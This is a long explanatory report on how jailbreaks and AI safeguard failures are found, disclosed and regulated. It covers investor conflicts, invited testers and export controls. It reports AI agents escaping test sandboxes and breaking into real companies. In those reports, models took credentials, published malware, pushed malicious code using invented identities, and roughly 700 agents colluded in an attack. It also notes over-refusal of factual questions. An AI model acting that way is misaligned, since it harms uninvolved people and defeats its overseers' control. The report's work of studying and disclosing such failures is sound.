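Most of these roles give a partner reason to prefer a quiet fix. But the developer first has to agree that something needs fixing, and Anthropic considered the June finding minor. If the developer disagrees, the partner must either drop the matter or raise it with someone else.

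### What a 1% fall would cost

A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon $742 million on paper when its stake was valued at $74.2 billion. That valuation was out of date by June because it reflected a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic from February. On Nolan's June estimate of the stake, the same fall would have cost Amazon between $1.35 billion and $1.6 billion.

The sums at stake in a single phone call are quite small for a company of Amazon's size, so they are a weaker reason for silence than they appear. *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) estimates that the stake, valued at the offer price, is about 5.5% of Amazon's market value, or $15 per Amazon share. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would therefore cost an Amazon shareholder about 15 cents a share. An executive deciding whether to report a jailbreak may care much more about being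 blamed for an attack.

Ordinary trading can also change the stake's value by far more than 1%. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares rose as high as $114.99 before closing at just over $97, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That drop cut the value of Amazon's stake by about $35 billion.

The larger problem with the calculation is that it ignores the potential cost of silence. Suppose that reporting a flaw is certain to cost Anthropic 1% of its value, and that saying nothing leaves some chance of an attack that would cost it 30%. A shareholder who cares only about money should report if the chance of an attack is above one in thirty. If the flaw is trivial, the chance is close to zero and the shareholder should keep quiet. The same stake can therefore justify reporting or silence, depending on how serious the finder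 thinks the flaw is.

The June shutdown's cost to Amazon is hard to estimate. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion before the dispute to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price in November, but nobody knows what the price would have been without the shutdown, or after an attack that the shutdown might have prevented.

### What is known of Amazon's motives

Amazon has not publicly explained why it tested Fable 5 or why Jassy told officials what the test found. Unnamed people familiar with the company said he did not single out any developer.

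The timing is better established. Nolan reported on 4 June that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and Jassy spoke to officials on 11 June. Amazon was then waiting for a share sale that would put a public price on one of its most valuable investments. Raising doubts about Anthropic's newest product at that point could have cost Amazon money.

The theory that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor is therefore hard to reconcile with its financial stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic had lost 10% of its value in June, Amazon would have lost at least $13.5 billion. To offset that, the $15 billion it first agreed to invest in OpenAI would have had to almost double in value. Higher sales of Nova could have made up some of the loss, but probably not most of it. The order also affected OpenAI, which was soon holding back a model of its own.

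Self-protection is a more plausible motive, because it required little of Amazon and no hostility towards Anthropic. Amazon hosted the model and sells computing to the government, and its researchers had written down a way past the model's safeguards. If an attacker had later used the technique, investigators could have found the report in Amazon's files. Concern about cyberattacks could also explain the phone call, as could a habit of answering officials' questions. No public evidence shows which explanation is right, and a large company can act on several motives at once.

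Amazon's warning is more likely to have been sincere because the company risked its own money by giving it. Officials seem to have reasoned this way when they stressed their source's credibility. But a company can sincerely misjudge how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, and the size of Amazon's investment has no bearing on that.

In June, officials could not have looked up the exact size of Amazon's stake, because Amazon did not publish the percentage. Nolan had to estimate it from filings. Outside estimates could be badly wrong. In October a PitchBook analyst, quoted by 董, estimated Google's holding at about 5.6%, but the final prospectus listed it as 13.4% after the offering. Google's late purchase of $10 billion in shares explains only a small part of the difference.

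### Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

Google has almost the same conflicts as Amazon, but a stronger rival product. Its 13.4% stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the offer price and also carries no votes. A contract limits that stake to 15%, according to court documents cited by Nolan. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, on the same terms as its promise to Amazon. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants, so it has more to gain than Amazon if they leave Claude.

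Microsoft agreed in late 2025 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and it resells Claude through its cloud. It has a much larger interest in OpenAI, owning about 27% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. A Microsoft researcher who breaks either company's safeguards would have a conflict of interest, because reporting a flaw in Claude could help OpenAI, Microsoft's main AI investment, while reporting one in GPT could hurt it.

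According to Technopolis News, Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic around the time Microsoft made its own commitment, and another $10 billion in the private share sale that accompanied the public offering. Nvidia also invests in OpenAI and sells chips to most of the industry. It has little to gain when customers move from one developer to another, but it would lose if a finding led governments to slow down all of them. Of the four companies, it probably has the simplest reason to prefer that failures be fixed without publicity.

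AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Google and a unit of the chipmaker TSMC also took part in that private sale. Many of the firms with the expertise to test a frontier model have now invested in at least one developer.

### What partners can see

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. In January 2025, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights such as a share of revenue, consultation and some forms of control or exclusivity, while the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

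FTC staff also found that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get. Engineers on both sides work together to make models run well on particular chips, so a partner may learn about a model's design and performance long before an outsider does. The FTC was concerned about competition and did not examine how partners report safeguard failures, but a company that knows how a model works is better placed to guess where its safeguards are weak.

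Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may learn things about its operations that help them compete. It adds that they may give scarce computing capacity to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lina Khan, who started the FTC inquiry when she led the agency, told Axios in November that the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared.

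Confidential knowledge of a model helps a partner find flaws but makes its findings harder to check. If Amazon reports a flaw it found through ordinary public access, an independent researcher can try to repeat the test, but only the developer and perhaps a government institute can repeat a test that depends on confidential knowledge. A partner could also have a commercial reason to stay silent that an independent researcher does not have, because it could use what it learns to strengthen its own models.

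The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at whether the same investments amounted to mergers. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

These decisions support the view that the investors do not run Anthropic, at least in 2024. They are weaker evidence about Amazon today, because the ruling on Amazon depended on Anthropic's size. Stan reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Even without formal influence, a partner learns about a model by hosting it and is credible when it contacts an official.

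### The Microsoft engineer who went public about DALL-E 3

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, concluded that he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and used the model in its own products. Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. He did, then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model until the company had fixed the problem.

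Jones says Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and that he did so but never got the explanation he asked for. In January 2024, after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread online, he described these events in another letter to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state.

OpenAI said it had investigated Jones's report and that the technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said the same about its own image tools. Microsoft also said it had wanted Jones to use internal channels so it could test the claim before he made it public, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI.

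In March 2024 Jones wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board about a related product, Copilot Designer, which he said produced violent and sexual images in response to harmless prompts. He asked Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. Microsoft soon blocked several of the prompts he had described, which suggests it took at least some of his examples seriously. However, those examples concerned the product's general behaviour and do not prove that his original bypass worked.

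Microsoft had invested in the company Jones criticized, so it had a financial reason to keep the matter private. But coordinated disclosure also recommends what Microsoft asked of him, which was to report the flaw privately, and many employers would object to a public letter about a partner's product. The weak point in Microsoft's response was that Jones had already used the private channel and was not satisfied with the result. Neither company offered him an independent body that could decide who was right.

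Microsoft and Amazon had similar ties to the developers involved, but Microsoft's lawyers tried to keep an employee's finding out of public view, while Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' finding to the government. A company's investment in a developer is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with a finding. It probably matters more who inside the company controls the finding and how much that person fears being blamed for keeping it secret.

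### Microsoft's tests of Grok

A cloud company can also act on a finding without reporting it outside the company. In May 2025, Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok 3 to its cloud customers. In July, the Grok chatbot on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages, and xAI released Grok 4 the same week.

Microsoft was slower to offer the new model, Grok 4. That summer, Tom Warren of The Verge, citing people at Microsoft, reported that the company had tested the model's safeguards with poor results and was limiting it to a private preview for selected customers. Microsoft made the model more widely available to its cloud customers in late September.

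The delay protected Microsoft's customers and gave xAI a commercial reason to improve the model, since being offered on a large cloud brings sales. It did not protect people using Grok 4 directly through xAI or X, where the model was already available. They heard about the tests only because somebody talked to a reporter, and Warren's account lacks the detail an outsider would need to judge how bad the results were.

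Microsoft was deciding whether to start selling a model, whereas Amazon tested Fable 5 in the week of its release, when customers could already use it. Refusing to host Fable 5 would therefore not have removed the risk. A host that thinks a flaw endangers the public, not only its own customers, has to involve the developer or a government.

### Unpublished findings as inside information

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, so someone who knows about an unpublished jailbreak could try to profit by trading them. US insider trading law comes mainly from rules against fraud. Broadly, a person breaks it by trading on material, non-public information in breach of a duty of trust to the company's shareholders or to the information's source. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. These rules also cover unlisted shares,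 but far more people can trade Anthropic's shares now that they are listed.

Most jailbreaks would not count as material information, because investors already know that every model has some. A universal jailbreak of a developer's main product might, and news that the government was about to take the product offline almost certainly would. In June, anyone who heard about the coming order on the Friday morning had information worth more to a trader than the jailbreak technique itself. The ban on insider trading also covers the officials, since the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that it applies to federal employees. No published account suggests that anyone traded on news of the jailbreak or the order.

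Whether a finder can legally trade on a flaw also depends on how they found it. An independent researcher who bypasses a public model's safeguards may owe the developer no duty of trust, and investors can often trade legally on their own research, as short sellers of companies with flawed products have done. A cloud partner that finds the same flaw through confidential access may owe that duty under its contract. The terms that covered Amazon's tests of Fable 5 are not public.

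Insider-trading rules could give an investor a reason to prefer early publication, but only if it plans to sell shares. If Amazon planned to sell some of its Anthropic shares while it held a serious unpublished finding, its lawyers would probably tell it to wait until the finding was public or no longer important.

Warning a government about a danger should not count as illegal tipping. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a case about an analyst who helped expose fraud at an insurance company, the US Supreme Court held that an insider who passes on confidential information commits this offence only if they do so for personal benefit. A finder that warns an official about a risk of cyberattacks is unlikely to meet that condition, provided it does not also tell someone who might trade on the information, such as a hedge fund.

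Anthropic also has new duties as a listed company. US law does not generally force listed companies to publish every important fact at once, so Anthropic can keep a jailbreak private while it works on a fix. But it must not mislead investors, for instance by claiming that nobody has broken a safeguard after somebody has. Regulation FD also restricts it from giving material information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential.

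That rule could affect how Anthropic shares jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, because three other members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, now own its shares. The Forum's limits on how members may use such information would seem to rule out trading on it, though members signed their agreement more than a year and a half before Anthropic's shares first traded on Nasdaq.

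## Are invited testers free to report what they find?

Invited testers can usually publish their main conclusions, but the developer decides what they may examine and for how long, and it can often remove details before publication. These testers get far better access than members of the public who report problems through a web form, and they generally own no part of the company they test. But they need the developer's cooperation for every test, and a developer embarrassed by a tester's findings may not invite that tester back for a long time.

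### Who tests, and on what terms

Developers run most safety tests themselves. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also gave outside testers different versions of the models, such as ones with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released at launch, says the testers' results contributed to the decision to release the models. The main outside testers differ in who pays them and how the public learns about their work.

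| Tester | Who pays | How findings reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The British government | Its own reports, and passages in developers' system cards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The US government | Its own reports, and developers' announcements |
| METR, a non-profit | Donors, while developers give it free use of their models | Its own reports, which developers can often redact |
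| Commercial firms such as Irregular and Trajectory Labs | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer's system card |

AISI has unusually free access. Anthropic let it choose its own tests of both models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), developers also let it switch off their classifiers so it can measure what a model could do for an attacker. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and has published results for two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

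CAISI's access to closed models also depends on agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited both could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and described them publicly in September. The process worked well, but OpenAI could patch these flaws like ordinary software bugs, and most jailbreaks can't be patched that way.

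METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. The terms of its reviews vary. For two reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Claude, Anthropic showed METR the full text, including passages cut from the public versions, and let it comment publicly on the cuts. METR (2025) judged the first set of cuts justified on balance, and METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in the same way.

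METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, which could again remove confidential material. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, "as a notice rather than a request for approval". It also offered a "silent exit option", whose name suggests that a company could drop out without the public hearing about it. METR admits that some details supporting its main claims were removed without a note in the text. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR's confidentiality rules cover even its relationships with developers, so outsiders may not always know that a test is under way.

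In 2025, Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either inside the company or outside. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card on the day it released the model, along with its view that it had largely fixed the problem in the final version. So even a tester's harshest finding can become public, but in this case the developer decided when to publish it.

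Commercial testers have the least control over what the public hears. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic printed AISI's findings in AISI's own words but summarised the work of three firms, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE. The most flattering result came from a partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic did not name this partner, so outsiders cannot ask it how it chose the jailbreaks.

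### What AISI found in GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

In April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks carried out by an AI agent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that OpenAI had supplied the requests, so they were ones it wanted the model to refuse. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The public learned about the failure and the updates, but had no independent confirmation that the model on sale was any safer.

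AISI had similar success with GPT-5.6 in July. Penligent (2026), a security company, reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. AISI had extensive access and partial inside knowledge of the safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would lack. Yet the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol held in FAR.AI's test the same month, so a model's score depends heavily on what its developer lets the tester see.

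Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, that the institute had jailbroken every system it had tested, so a jailbreak by AISI is not alarming in itself. The effort required is more informative. Davies said the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

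Anthropic published interim results from AISI's tests of Fable 5 and released the model before AISI had finished testing. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it through a whole one. AISI warned that these times could not be used to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had worked in a compressed period with methods it was still adapting.

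In the same card, Anthropic concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The safeguards lasted a few hours against single questions and held against complete attacks for as long as AISI had been able to test them.

The claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is accurate only under some definitions of the term. In its account of the cyber tests, Anthropic makes that claim only about its public bounty and Trajectory Labs. The public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task, but participants were attacking Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5. Trajectory Labs also tested mostly Opus 4.8.

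Anthropic's card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. AISI could not reliably complete long tasks, so its results do not contradict the claim. Under CNAS's looser definition, AISI may well have found a universal jailbreak on its first day.

These findings were public on 9 June, two days before Andy Jassy spoke to US officials. According to the system card, AISI, a government institute, had got Fable 5 to answer questions about exploiting vulnerabilities and, at times, to carry out parts of an attack. That looks at least as serious as what Amazon found, yet no government is known to have acted on it. AISI had presented its result with caveats and was still working with Anthropic on the safeguards, whereas Jassy took his concern directly to people with the power to act. The officials may also not have read the result, which was on page 66 of a very long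 document.

### Test runs that broke into real companies

Testing can itself cause harm that somebody has to disclose. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched records from 141,006 of its own test runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude entered the systems of real organisations. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a firm that builds simulated networks for measuring hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

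In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed before the host site removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all cyber tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and it notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. When it published on 30 July, it still had not managed to reach one of the victims. A week is very quick by the standards of software disclosure. Early publication was also fairly safe, because Anthropic could remove the danger by stopping the tests.

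These incidents took much longer to discover than to disclose. The earliest dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed it. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Irregular was free to publish, but that made no difference because it did not know there was anything to report.

The first account was also incomplete. Anthropic had asked METR to investigate, and while gathering records for it, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its earlier search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported this and described a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, that found nothing else as serious.

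Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had seemed to believe it was in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

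METR's request for records had therefore improved the company's work before METR published anything. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

All four incidents came from one supplier's environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the site's summer report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and argues that the problem is in the testing supply chain. While working for one client, a firm that tests for several developers may find a fault that endangers the others. If its contracts forbid it to discuss one client's work with another, it cannot warn the other clients without permission.

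### When AISI's own test went wrong

Two days before Anthropic published its account, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

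AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing in early August, it told GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. It also acknowledged that its staff had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' classifiers off, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve them within the rules.

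At first neither Anthropic nor AISI was sure what the model had understood. Anthropic's statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. On 23 October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which shifted the emphasis from the test back to the model.

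Anthropic said in September that it would assess the records of AISI's test separately. It had already built a simulated hacking exercise, modelled on the Irregular incidents, that could be solved only by breaking the rules. In the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation.

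AISI's account is easier to believe because AISI listed its own mistakes, even though it had a reason to blame the model. Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, but its September results count against its own model, which makes its account easier to believe too.

AISI can evidently publish findings that developers would rather not see, and it has continued to do so. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Its choice of METR as the independent reviewer for the July incident is less reassuring, because METR lists AISI among its funders.

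### What testers depend on

The clearest account of an agreement between a tester and a developer comes from the Hugging Face case. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

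OpenAI first planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run experiments on OpenAI's models. The terms let them describe the general scope of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 extracts and asked them to paraphrase some of the others.

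The researchers state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the emphasis and tone in places in response to OpenAI's comments.

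The limits on scope mattered more than the cuts. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the attackers got, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The delay was one of the most embarrassing parts of the affair for OpenAI, but the investigators had agreed not to assess how the company handled the incident.

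Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day as the researchers' 91-page report. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it. A reader who saw both could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free model access and donations from developers' employees as examples. METR has since stopped taking those donations. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it never meant to claim that it had audited anybody or provided meaningful oversight, though developers benefit when the public assumes it has.

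People also move between testers and developers. AISI advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Experience inside a developer helps a tester know where to look. Moves from tester to developer are probably riskier, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. There is no public evidence that any of these moves changed a finding.

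### The undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models. Epoch only then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong pointed this out and said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

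Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract had forbidden Epoch to reveal the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have insisted on being able to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was preparing a set of problems that OpenAI would not see.

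The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so the result does not show that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch's NDA hid the reason to read the results with caution, rather than the findings themselves, as an ordinary NDA would. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safeguards, but a safety tester could sign the same kind of contract.

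### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models, and they published the results simultaneously in late August. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including work on drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted some jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

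A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, but Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models. Neither report glossed over the other company's faults or attacked it. The arrangement continued even though Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude a few weeks before publication for alleged breaches of its terms. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests.

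However, the exchange took place under easy conditions. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so no finding could delay a launch. Each used tests it had designed around its own models, and the two companies had agreed in advance what to test and when to publish. Amazon and Anthropic appear to have had no such agreement about the jailbreak of Fable 5.

### Proposals for greater independence

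Publishing the terms would be the easiest change. A tester could state who paid, who chose the scope, how long the work lasted and what the developer could remove, as Wijk and colleagues did. This would have prevented the controversy over FrontierMath. If a developer objects that such details could reveal an unreleased model, the tester could publish them at launch.

Limits on redaction are harder to enforce. A contract could restrict cuts to trade secrets, personal data and information that would help an attacker, and could guarantee the tester's right to say when a cut matters. METR already does something similar in its redaction statements. But METR admits that deciding whether a cut matters is subjective, and the person deciding usually wants to be invited back. A second reviewer who has the full text and no continuing relationship with the developer could check those decisions.

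Testers also need enough time and access to the version that customers will use. AISI did not get a full testing period for Fable 5 and could not verify OpenAI's last repair to GPT-5.5. Developers can reasonably answer that each extra week of testing delays a product, and that they change their safeguards too often for any test to be final. They could still let testers continue after the launch, as Anthropic did with AISI, and commit to publishing the later results even if they are worse.

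If a common fund paid testers and someone other than the developer chose them, their next contract would depend less on a favourable report. METR shows that a tester can manage without fees, but it and Redwood used $400,000 of credits in one short investigation, which suggests how much a tester would need to raise to work without any help from developers. Government money brings its own complications, as AISI's choice of METR shows.

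The most ambitious proposals concern serious incidents. METR has called for independent investigations of their root causes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Hugging Face report criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree.

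Wijk and colleagues see value in the voluntary approach. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way and gave them more data when they asked, which a company facing a hostile investigator might not do. But their footnote is the best argument for making access compulsory. They softened some of their choices because a developer can decline to invite anyone next time, and they would have had less reason to do so if access were compulsory.

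## When may or must a finding go to a government, and what can the government do?

If a developer rejects a finder's report, the finder can still take it to a government but seldom has to. No general US federal law requires anyone to report a jailbreak that has not yet caused harm. California, New York and the European Union require some reports, but only from developers, and almost always after something serious has happened. Outsiders may report voluntarily, and some can use official channels that California and the EU have opened.

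A government's power to act on a finding does not depend on whether anyone had to report it. Amazon had no known legal duty to tell US officials about Fable 5, but its warning led to an order that closed the model to users worldwide. California's reporting law requires developers to file reports but gives the state no power to suspend a model.

### How export controls reached an AI model

The US Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can also write privately to a company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*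 explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

On 16 June, Bloomberg published Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two powers in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an export might serve military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

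The regulations also contain a "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip designer who shows restricted plans to a French engineer in Texas would be exporting them to France under this rule. The rule doesn't cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

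The control led to a worldwide shutdown because the letter covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic could not quickly check which users were American. A user's location doesn't show their nationality. If the letter had covered only users abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block them by location and kept serving everyone in the United States.

The order could also have affected Anthropic's customers directly. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that a company might be making deemed exports if its foreign employees used internal tools that passed requests to Fable 5. Some of those tools switch automatically to a developer's newest model, so a company could have done this unknowingly.

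### Was the order lawful?

The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as receiving it. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model). A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

BIS had also told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions saying this, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that Commerce did not already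 have that power.

The government could reply that access to a model can be enough to copy some of its abilities. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which someone works out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. The deemed export rule doesn't cover that version, even though it can be reverse engineered, so access doesn't normally count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract the technology.

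Another theory is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Detailed help with a cyberattack might qualify. This theory fits Amazon's finding best because it makes the safeguards legally important. If they work, no controlled information reaches the user. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any forbidden answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user on this theory, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to rely on, which Anthropic disputed.

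The order's breadth is also hard to reconcile with the military intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian accountant, just as it did to serve a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

There is also a free speech objection. Export regulations exempt published software, and US sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials". In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers a chatbot's answers. Anthropic would also struggle to combine the exemption for published software with its best argument, that users never receive the model, because relying on the exemption would mean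 saying that it has distributed the model widely.

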